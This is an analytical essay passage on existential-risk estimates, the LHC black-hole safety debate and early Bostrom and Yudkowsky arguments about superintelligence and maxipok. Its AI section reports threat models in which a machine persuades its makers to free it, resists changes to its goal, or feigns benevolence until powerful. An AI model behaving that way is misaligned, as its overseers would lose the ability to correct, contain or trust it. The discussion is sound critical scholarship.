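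To raise the total from 16% to 19%, the risks missing from the list would together need to be about 4%. Respondents suggested many candidates, including climate disasters, asteroids, physics experiments and "unknowable" threats. But the calculation may count some disasters twice, because armies might use nanotechnological weapons or engineered diseases in a war. Replacing "all wars" with "all nuclear wars" avoids most of this double counting, lowers the total to 13% and leaves about 7% for the missing risks.

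However, the medians for individual hazards don't have to combine to give the median for overall risk. Suppose three people each give a different hazard a 30% chance of ending humanity and the other two hazards no chance. The median for each hazard is zero, but the median for overall risk is 30%.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They called the survey informal and warned that some people who left a question blank might have meant zero. Such blanks could make the reported median much too high. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5%. If four others leave the question blank because they think the risk is zero, the median of all nine views is 1%.

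They also expected several biases to affect the answers. People tend to think a general outcome more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen, and to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind. Many participants had just spent days listening to talks about how humanity might die out.

### Who was in the room

The survey's respondents were not a random sample of experts, because most people who think human extinction is too unlikely to be worth studying would not have gone to Oxford to discuss it. Wood, whose job was to spot trends that might surprise a smartphone software company, took time off work to attend.

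The speakers included several people who worked full-time on nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or the future of humanity. People who choose such careers probably think the technology more feasible, and more dangerous, than most scientists do. But specialists on asteroids or influenza had no particular knowledge of nanotechnological weapons, so their answers would not necessarily have been better. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a grey dot, but they did not say how many people had responded or separate the answers by profession, so readers cannot tell whether the 5% estimate for nanotechnological weapons came mainly from people who had studied them or had just heard about them.

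### Five estimates of different things

Writers often compare the 19% with earlier estimates of the overall danger. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% risk of human extinction each year, or about 9.5% a century. As Beard and colleagues explain, deciding how much to discount benefits to future generations required such an estimate, because those generations might not exist to receive them.

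| Source | Outcome | Period | Chance | Yearly risk, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie (1996) | Extinction | Five centuries | 30% | 0.07% |
| Bostrom (2002) | Extinction or permanent loss of potential | None given | At least 25% | Unknown |
| Rees (2003) | Collapse or severe setback of civilisation | To 2100 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Stern Review (2006) | Extinction | One century | 9.5% | 0.1% |
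| Oxford survey (2008) | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 0.23% |

Leslie's yearly risk is less than a third of the survey's, because his 30% covers more than five times as long as the survey's 19%. Only Leslie, the Stern Review and the survey estimated the same outcome, and even their yearly figures differ by a factor of three.

The estimates are also not independent of one another. Bostrom organised the conference and helped write up the survey, and Rees had written the foreword to the book. Many respondents probably knew both men's figures before they gave their own.

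Beard and colleagues reviewed all the methods that researchers had used for such estimates and found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. They rated surveys "Medium" for rigour, slightly above individual judgements, but "Low" for handling uncertainty and for usefulness. Pooling many answers can cancel out individual mistakes, but only if people judge separately and do not share the same bias. Beard and colleagues doubted that anyone could ensure this at a conference.

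They preferred structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and answer again. The workshop held the day after the conference recommended this technique to governments, although the institute had just published only a single round of guesses itself. It also recommended prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices reflect how likely they think each event is.

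Nobody would be alive to collect the winnings from an ordinary bet on human extinction. At the conference, Hanson instead suggested trading tickets to refuges that might protect their occupants from particular disasters. If traders became more worried about a disaster, the price of the relevant tickets would rise. Some of the audience found this distasteful, and one person asked how anyone could "gamble on mass death". Wood suspected the scheme would be impractical but liked the idea of a warning that did not depend on a few experts.

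Replacing opinion with calculation does not always help either. Beard and colleagues found two studies that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research. The two results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### "Probing the Improbable"

On the last day of the conference, three researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute discussed a different kind of estimate, a calculated probability so small that the risk seems negligible. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, argues that a calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Anyone deciding whether to accept the risk must also allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong.

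Let *X* mean that the disaster happens and *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first term is the risk the experts calculated, multiplied by the chance that they are right. The second is the risk if they are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they are wrong.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. To finish the calculation we also need the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that this was one in 1,000 as well:

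0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, 1,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, but the result depends heavily on the number that is hardest to estimate.

| Risk of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
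| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The correction matters only when the original estimate is tiny. If a report puts a risk at 10%, allowing for a small chance of error might change the estimate to 10.001%. Doubt about a very low estimate nearly always raises it, because there is almost no room for the true figure to be lower.

Ord and colleagues had some evidence that a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw was not too pessimistic. One study estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. These figures are hard to apply directly because most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and biologists and doctors may make different mistakes from physicists.

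They suggested looking separately at three places where an argument can fail. The underlying theory may be wrong, as it was when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The theory may be right but the model may omit something important, as with the Castle Bravo bomb. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

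The Brookhaven collider, which Posner had wanted to close, was a good test case. The CERN study that put its risk below 1 in 500 million a year relied on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the study's limit on the annual risk. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument, which was that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed. The risk was still extremely low after their correction, so an argument can be flawed even when its conclusion is true.

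### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN was about to start a much more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva. Critics feared that it would produce a tiny black hole that would fall into the Earth and slowly consume it. Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that the safety argument had changed several times. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might make one if space had extra dimensions. A CERN group then argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once, but nobody had observed such evaporation, and a leading theorist questioned it in 2004.

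In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a safety argument with three layers. They first argued that several different theories predict that small black holes evaporate.

The second layer covers black holes that do not evaporate. Cosmic rays would also make black holes, and any with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth. The planet's survival suggests that these are harmless. A collider could therefore create a new danger only if its black holes quickly lost their charge, and Giddings and Mangano thought this was probably incompatible with black holes that never evaporate.

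In the third layer, they assumed that stable, uncharged black holes were possible after all. In some versions of the theory, such a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left. In the others, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, but astronomers observe many very old stars of both kinds.

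Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each layer still offers protection if the one before it fails. If each layer had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a billion cases. But the same two people wrote all three arguments, using some of the same physics, so a mistake in one might well affect another.

Ord and colleagues then asked how safe the machine would have to be. The Earth had about 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be confident of that, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

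Their case is most open to challenge here. Even without a detailed calculation, a disaster would require that the collider could make black holes, that they did not evaporate and that they grew fast enough to matter. If each of these had an independent one-in-ten chance, the risk would be 0.1%, just inside the limit. Neither side has data to settle this, and an opponent could reply that the three become more likely if the accepted physics is wrong, or that 1,000 expected deaths is far too many to accept for an experiment.

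The physicists saw no reason to think in these terms. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", and CERN's safety group said the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety report, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". He said that new speculations kept appearing, but the answer "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument".

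Other physicists thought it was misleading to talk about tiny probabilities. CERN's chief scientist, Jos Engelen, pointed out that quantum mechanics gives a pen some chance of falling through a table, although nobody has ever seen it happen. According to Johnson, CERN officials had instructions to say the probability of a disaster was zero. When Rees said the risk was no more than one in 50 million, Ellis contacted him and got a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

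Johnson accepted that the public may mistake an upper limit on a risk for an estimate of it. But he thought the pen was a poor comparison, because the critics had described a specific way this machine might cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues gave a similar answer to the objection that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil. Nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it.

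Mangano spoke at the Oxford conference two days before Ord's group. He said that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived was less than 10^−40. If the calculation is right, this is very strong evidence that the collider is safe, but the figure is not the risk of running the collider. By Ord's reasoning, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is far greater than 10^−40, so the remaining risk depends almost entirely on the chance of a mistake.

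In 2007 one of the collider's magnet units broke apart during a test, and the head of the American laboratory that had built it said that four engineering reviews had overlooked "some very simple balance of forces". This error in building the machine is little evidence about the physics of black holes, but it shows that experts can miss a simple mistake, which makes a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw look rather optimistic.

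CERN started the collider in September 2008 and by 2015 had refitted it to run close to its full design energy. The Earth's survival since then is almost no evidence against a risk as small as one in a million.

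## Artificial intelligence as both a danger and a protection

Closing a collider removes whatever danger it posed, though physicists learn less as a result. Artificial intelligence was a harder case because a machine intelligent enough to destroy humanity might also protect it from other hazards. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the two founding authors who wrote most about this, both expected somebody to build such a machine eventually, so they asked when it should arrive and what people would need to know by then.

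### Which technology should come first

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom gave an example of how superintelligence could go wrong. Someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Yet later in the paper he listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting.

He doubted that bans would work, so he wanted to get protective technologies developed before dangerous ones, an approach he called "differential technological development". In biology, this means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and better diagnostics before new weapons. In nanotechnology, it means having a working defence before many countries can build destructive replicators. He considered a development neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless "countries we identify as responsible" made it.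 That exception is hard to apply because most governments consider themselves responsible.

Bostrom thought superintelligence and nanotechnology were both dangerous, but that it mattered which came first. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what". If superintelligence came first, it could advise governments and speed up nanotechnology so much that little time would pass between the first self-replicating nanomachines and a defence against them. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help, and having it would do little to make superintelligence safer.

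Bostrom allowed one main exception. Engineers might reach superintelligence by uploading a human mind and improving it, and nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. Anyone who thought it important to take that route might therefore want nanotechnology first. Bostrom listed an upload taking over the world among the existential risks he called "shrieks", and he did not claim that the route was safe.

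Some invented probabilities show how the argument works. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of causing an existential disaster if people face it alone, and a 2% chance if a friendly superintelligence is there to help. If *S* is the risk from superintelligence and *N* the risk from nanotechnology, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − *S*) × (1 − *N*)

| Order of arrival | *S* | *N* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
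| Superintelligence first | 30% | 2% | 31% |
| Nanotechnology first | 30% | 20% | 44% |
| Superintelligence first, in a hurry | 50% | 2% | 51% |
| Nanotechnology first, extra time spent on safety | 10% | 20% | 28% |

The first two rows give Bostrom's argument, and on those numbers he is right. But they assume that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If trying to develop it before nanotechnology raised its risk from 30% to more than about 43%, developing nanotechnology first would be safer. The last row shows that a delay can also be worthwhile if researchers use it well.

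The benefit of getting superintelligence first also depends on how dangerous nanotechnology is. If nanotechnology alone had only a 1% chance of causing a disaster, getting superintelligence first could lower the total risk by at most 0.7 percentage points, which would be little reason to hurry. Nobody has yet built the nanotechnology Bostrom feared. Someone could make the same argument about engineered diseases or nuclear war, but they would have to explain how a superintelligence would prevent them.

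If people could avoid ever building superintelligence, the total risk in this example would be 20%, lower than in any row of the table. The argument therefore depends on the claim that somebody will build it anyway, which Bostrom supported only with general remarks about how hard bans are to enforce.

### "With great care, as soon as possible"

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) explained that he expected so much from the first superintelligence because it could do scientific research better than any human and improve its own hardware and code. He thought reaching human-level artificial intelligence would be much harder than going from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take "days rather than years". The first superintelligence might then have no rivals. Even if its makers kept it on an isolated computer and let it communicate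 only by text, it might persuade them to release it. His evidence was an informal experiment by Yudkowsky, which is weak support for a claim about superhuman persuasion.

Almost everything would then depend on the machine's top goal. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. It would turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. The same reasoning gave him some hope, because a machine whose top goal was to help people would not deliberately change it if that meant people would get less help. He admitted that this applies only to a mind with a clearly defined top goal, which humans may not have.

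Bostrom also thought the programmers might not need to spell out everything people value. They could ask the machine to work out what we would want if we had better memories, were more intelligent and had thought about it for a very long time. This would reduce the danger of a badly worded instruction, but the machine would already need to have the goal of acting on the answer.

He repeated the argument about nanotechnology and concluded that the overall risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Care and speed can conflict, and the paper has no rule for deciding between them. In "Astronomical Waste", published the same year, he accepted an enormous delay in settling space for a small reduction in risk. That suggests care should usually come first, unless people face serious dangers while they wait.

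### Minds that are not human

Yudkowsky (2006) circulated a much longer treatment of the subject. It appeared in Bostrom and Ćirković's book as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He wrote that he had found no major earlier works to cite. He thought the greatest danger was that people would "conclude too early that they understand" artificial intelligence, mostly because they picture it as a human mind.

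We predict what other people will do by imagining ourselves in their place. According to Yudkowsky, this works because evolution has given all humans much the same mental machinery. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection would have little effect. Complex adaptations can evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has the necessary parts. Humans in every known culture therefore feel anger, fear and joy, but a machine that did not evolve with us need not feel any of them.

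In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and artificial intelligences could be anywhere else on the map. Two AIs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

Knowing this does not prevent the mistake. In a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, people who firmly believed that God could be everywhere at once retold stories about him as if he were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Others read the same stories with an all-seeing supercomputer in place of God, and they also pictured it as too human, though less so.

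Someone who is told that other minds may not share human desires can still go on assuming that they do. Yudkowsky's example was old magazine covers showing a giant insect from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed that an insect would too. If someone points this out, the artist can reply that an advanced alien might redesign itself to like soft skin. But an alien that likes shells has no reason to want that change. In the same way, a machine clever enough to understand human kindness would not necessarily want to be kind.

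Artificial intelligence can still be predictable. Engineers cannot tell whether an arbitrary structure will carry 30 tonnes, but they can design a bridge that they know will. Yudkowsky feared that programmers would instead keep adding methods that worked until they had an intelligent machine they did not understand, and then assume it was friendly. He thought that not knowing how to make it friendly would be deadly only if they were unaware of their ignorance.

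### Building the wrong thing, or building it wrongly

Yudkowsky divided failures into two loose groups. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing, so that even success would not help anybody. He pointed out that many early communists were honest, intelligent people with good intentions. If they had been able to build a superintelligence, they might have programmed it to impose communism, and the machine would have kept doing so even when people turned out to be miserable.

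In a technical failure, the programmers may want the right thing but misunderstand what their code does. Yudkowsky's example was a story about researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly classified all the photographs they had kept out of training but did no better than chance in the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, but it illustrates how a system can pass all its makers' tests without having learned what they intended.

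Such a mistake could be much more serious in a powerful machine. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training machines to value human happiness, which they would recognise from signs such as smiles. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

Critics found scenarios like this incoherent. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* considers a machine that tries to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains to enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine. It argues that most people would think a human who proposed this was insane, so the machine should not be called superintelligent. Whether this is right depends partly on the meaning of "intelligent", which Bostrom and Yudkowsky used for the ability to achieve aims, whatever those aims are. Such a machine might know that its makers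 would be horrified but have no goal that made this matter. The objection is stronger if the makers have taught the machine to do what they intend, but how to teach it that is the problem Yudkowsky wanted to solve.

### Why capability might jump

Yudkowsky's main reason to expect a jump came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine able to improve itself would become better at finding further improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes, is greater than one. Physicists built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 by adding layers of graphite and uranium. When *k* reached 1.0006, the reaction began to double every two minutes.

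Similar arithmetic applies to improvements. If each one leads to others worth *k* times as much, and *k* is below one, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

The total improvement is twice the original if *k* is 0.5, ten times if it is 0.9 and 100 times if it is 0.99. If *k* stays at one or above, the total has no limit. A small advance could therefore turn a program that soon stops improving into one that keeps improving.

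Human evolution suggested something similar, since chimpanzees are very close relatives of ours but only humans developed advanced technology. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) added a reason involving hardware. If programming is the main obstacle, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the right program. Once they find it, they could run many fast copies at once.

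Yudkowsky imagined how quickly a machine might gain physical power. Once it could predict how proteins fold, it might order custom-made molecules from existing laboratories and use them to build simple nanomachines. He guessed that this could take about a week, during which a machine thinking a million times faster than a human would do over 19,000 years' worth of thinking. He stressed that the scenario was speculative, and it is the weakest part of the argument, because experiments can fail for reasons that thinking alone doesn't reveal. Programs can now predict the shapes of many proteins, and self-copying machines have not followed, but this barely tests his scenario because the programs do only one of the tasks in it.

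### Who has to cooperate

Yudkowsky then classified safety strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, such as most voters or most researchers. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money.

Yudkowsky objected to bans like the one Joy had proposed because he thought that giving up a technology altogether usually required unanimity, and that relying on unanimity was unrealistic. Suppose 100 groups could each build a machine that destroys the world, and each has a 99% chance of keeping a promise not to. The chance that all of them keep their promises is 0.99^100, or about 37%, while the chance that most of them do is almost 100%.

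If artificial intelligence improves gradually, a majoritarian strategy, which needs only most researchers to cooperate, might be enough. Most researchers would not want to build harmful machines, and they could learn from one another's successes. The law could require them to publish their safety plans and penalise those whose machines caused damage. But if capability jumps, the first machine past some threshold might determine what happens to everyone. Laws that only most researchers obeyed would then be of little use. One group would have to build a friendly machine before anyone else built a dangerous one, and succeed at the first attempt.

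Yudkowsky thought jumps in AI's intelligence were more likely than not, so he planned mainly for them. He argued that this work would still be useful if progress turned out to be gradual, while a plan that relied on gradual progress could be fatal if there was a jump.

Yudkowsky considered faster computers harmful on balance, because they reduce the skill needed to build artificial intelligence but do nothing to make it friendly. Bostrom had recommended pursuing information technology "as vigorously as possible", partly because it could make people collectively smarter. But like Bostrom, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, as long as it was friendly.

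Yudkowsky did not think programmers could add friendliness to a finished machine. He expected that work to take years, and he thought the methods that were improving fastest might be unsuitable. Nobody could easily tell, for example, how neural networks reached their decisions. His nightmare was that researchers would end up with powerful methods that could produce only unfriendly machines. The leading laboratories now build large neural networks that researchers only partly understand. This is close to what he feared, but researchers disagree about whether such systems can be made safe.

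Yudkowsky also doubted that uploading would come first. He argued that anyone able to scan and improve a human brain would already have far more computing power, and probably more knowledge of how minds work, than they needed to build an artificial one. He compared this approach to making a jumbo jet by enlarging a bird. He warned that enhanced humans might go insane or use their intelligence to build a dangerous machine.

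### The objections

Superintelligence can provide the protection that Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped for only if people first solve the problem that makes it dangerous. In the example above, the 2% risk from nanotechnology applies only if the superintelligence is friendly. Both men knew this, which is why Bostrom used the words "with great care" and Yudkowsky specified a *friendly* machine. They sensibly concluded that people should start the safety work early, but this doesn't show that the work will succeed in time.

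Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that programmers might succeed by guaranteeing what a machine was trying to do, even if they could not guarantee the result. For example, nobody can guarantee that the chess computer Deep Blue will beat the world champion, but an engineer can check that it searches for winning moves rather than losing ones. They also hoped that a machine would keep its goals when it upgraded itself, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But their only working examples were theoretical toy systems.

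Belief in a friendly machine might also encourage people to hurry. In *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) quoted a 1996 essay in which the young Yudkowsky calculated that the transformation would arrive in 2021 and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky seemed more excited than frightened then, and that some admirers thought he might be the only person clever enough to solve the problem. Yudkowsky later disowned parts of the essay.

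By 2010 he and his colleagues were warning of an arms race in which the winner might be whoever was "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". They also thought the benefits of artificial intelligence would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. But a group that thinks it must be first has a reason to join the race, even if it would prefer that there were no race.

It is less clear whether this happened. One contributor to the discussion *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* doubts that Yudkowsky's institute provoked anyone by trying to build a friendly AI itself, and guesses that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, expected the institute to fail and did not consider it a competitor. But the contributor sees a strong initial case that Yudkowsky sped up AI development by giving talks and introducing people to each other. If so, warnings about the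 danger may have helped make the technology more attractive.

Goertzel made two further criticisms, which were of Bostrom's later book on superintelligence and Yudkowsky's collected essays, not the 2008 chapter. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky often argued that a disaster was possible and then wrote as if they had shown it was likely. He also thought they treated a problem with machines that maximise a reward as a problem with artificial intelligence in general. Yudkowsky and colleagues had argued in 2010 that many kinds of AI would tend to become maximisers, and that an unsafe one might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful. Even if they were right about this tendency, that would not show how likely a disaster is, so Goertzel's first criticism still stands.

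Goertzel, who was trying to build advanced AI himself, also disliked the idea that a small elite might develop it in secret. This is a real drawback of a local strategy, because one group would choose the goals of a machine that might rule everybody. Bostrom had warned in 2003 that its builders might make it serve only themselves.

### Hanson and gradual growth

Hanson thought a single AI project was very unlikely to jump ahead and outgrow the rest of the world by itself. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at length on a blog in 2008, and their exchange appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson thought machine intelligence might make the world economy grow far faster than it ever had, but he expected that growth to come from many firms trading and copying one another's innovations, as in earlier economic revolutions.

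This would change both the argument about order and the safety plan. Among many machines of similar ability, some might help people defend against nanotechnology, but others might help people attack. People could not rely on a single friendly superintelligence to keep the peace. But they could learn from smaller accidents, and laws that most developers obeyed would do more good.

Yudkowsky replied that earlier revolutions, such as writing and science, had helped people make discoveries but left the human brain much as it was 10,000 years ago. He thought past economic growth was a poor guide to the effects of a machine that redesigned its own thinking, because such a machine would be improving the source of discovery.

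That is a good reason to expect something new, but not to expect *k* to stay above one. The easiest improvements may come first, and each later one may take more work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepted that the argument needed more precision and proposed that each side write down how much extra ability it expected from a given investment in intelligence, so that people could compare its claims with history. The announcement, *New report*, cites as evidence the long period over which human ancestors evolved larger brains, which suggests that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful. But this evidence concerns what helped animals survive and reproduce, and it may not apply to computer programs.

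Later writers often made weaker claims. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote only that human-level machines might lead "fairly rapidly" to far more capable ones. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even for cases where AI merely speeds up progress or where the gains soon run out. So far, several competing companies have improved their systems over years, as Hanson would have expected. This does not refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about machines that can take over the research themselves.

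In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, the kind of plan Yudkowsky had once dismissed as unworkable. Bostrom still thought building it could be worth the risk. In his 2026 paper on timing, which considered only people already alive, he often found it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, has defended its work on the grounds that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Like Bostrom's argument in 2002, this depends on the assumption that somebody will build it whatever anyone else decides.

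## Bostrom's 2013 paper: a revised classification and the case for global priority

By 2013, Bostrom had written about existential risk for more than a decade, but his definition, estimates of future populations and policy advice were spread across several papers. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), published in *Global Policy* that February, brought them together. A 2011 version had a bolder title, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*.

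Bostrom no longer gave his own figure for the total risk. He wrote that people who had examined the question typically put it at 10% to 20% this century, and cited the Oxford survey's 19% and the Stern Review's 9.5%. Neither figure is strong evidence, and both cover only extinction. He acknowledged that the best estimate might be much higher or lower, and thought the size of the possible loss was a better reason to take the risk seriously.

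### Technological maturity and the new classes

The four classes of 2002 depended on posthumanity. The 2013 paper replaced this with "technological maturity", which Bostrom defined as having capabilities that give "a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" that anyone could achieve. A mature civilisation could, but need not, settle space, redesign its own biology and build superintelligent machines. "Humanity" again meant all intelligent life that originated on Earth.

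| 2013 class | What happens | Closest 2002 class |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | Bangs |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunches |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and cannot be put right | Shrieks, and whimpers caused by competition |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for ever | Whimpers caused by outsiders, such as hostile aliens |

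The new scheme fixed several problems. In the 2002 scheme, a bang had to be fairly sudden, so a species that dwindled away over centuries had no clear place. The word "premature" in the new definition separates a disaster from a natural end. If humanity flourishes until the universe runs out of usable energy, Bostrom counts its extinction as an "existential success". The 2002 paper listed a world government that nobody could overthrow as both a crunch and a shriek. The new scheme puts it under stagnation if it keeps technology from reaching maturity, and under flawed realisation if it reaches maturity and then squanders it.

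The revised classification also made clearer which classes depend on a judgement about value. An observer can recognise extinction or stagnation without deciding what makes a future good, but cannot do the same for flawed realisation or subsequent ruination. Bostrom still did not say exactly which mature civilisations would count as failures.

Permanent stagnation can take three forms: civilisation collapses and never recovers, levels off far below maturity, or keeps collapsing and recovering. Bostrom doubted that the third could go on for very long, because the cause would have to destroy civilisation every time without ever killing everyone. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending in either maturity or extinction, the chance of the pattern lasting beyond 50 cycles would be about 0.5%.

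In one kind of flawed realisation, machines that have no conscious experiences have replaced people. Their civilisation might be enormously rich, but nobody would enjoy the wealth. In another, humanity starts well but has already split into rival factions, whose competition gradually destroys what they value.

Bostrom thought people today need not worry about subsequent ruination, since all they can do about it is help humanity reach maturity in good condition. He also thought such ruination might be very unlikely. If people lived on many planets, a disaster on one could not kill everyone. Few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee most threats.

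### Counting future lives

Like Parfit, Bostrom assumed that the Earth would remain habitable for another billion years. If it can support at least a billion people throughout, that makes at least 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each.

His larger estimates covered every star humanity could ever reach. In 2003 he had counted only the Virgo Supercluster, with about 10^13 stars. The 2013 figures imply roughly 10^19 stars, a million times as many. If one star in 1,000 has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years, biological humans could live a total of 10^34 years. If computers powered by the stars ran copies of human minds, the total would be 10^54 years.

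The value of a small cut in risk is the number of future lives multiplied by the size of the cut. For a cut of one in 100 million, or a millionth of a percentage point, the results are:

| Future | Potential lives | Lives gained on average |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth | 10^16 | 10^8 (100 million) |
| Biological people settle space | 10^32 | 10^24 |
| Computers run human minds | 10^52 | 10^44 |

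Bostrom went further. He supposed that the largest estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, and that someone could lower the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^−20. He valued this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20. His own numbers give

10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30

so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. An error of that size would ruin most calculations. Here it makes no difference to the conclusion, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the method.

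These numbers also bear on Cremer and Kemp's complaint that Bostrom treats a peaceful, sustainable society as a disaster like extinction. In 2013 he wrote that stagnation and the other non-extinction classes were "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, because the losses could be similarly enormous. A billion people living happily on Earth for a billion years would achieve one part in 10^16 of what biological people could achieve by settling space. If only the total matters, that is almost as bad as dying out now. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt that only the total matters.

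Bostrom tried to show that other moral views also support preventing existential disasters. The philosopher Robert Adams had described the future of humanity as a shared project that includes justice, science, art and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom added that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that most people would probably favour prevention if they thought about it carefully. These are good reasons to care about survival, but they do not make it trillions of times more important than everything else.

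### Maxipok

Bostrom summed up his practical advice in a rule he called "maxipok". The 2002 version was to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The 2013 wording is nearly identical, but Bostrom stated more explicitly that the rule was for "impersonal" moral action, so it does not override personal duties such as caring for one's children.

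In 2002, Bostrom had called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning a rule for finding something good enough instead of the best. Under maxipok, an acceptable future and a wonderful one count the same, and the only goal is to make it as likely as possible that humanity gets one or the other.

Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst possible outcome of any action is extinction, because however careful people are, a bubble of altered space from a distant galaxy could destroy the Earth at any moment. Under maximin, people should therefore assume that this will happen and do whatever would be best in that case. Bostrom joked that this meant we should all start partying.

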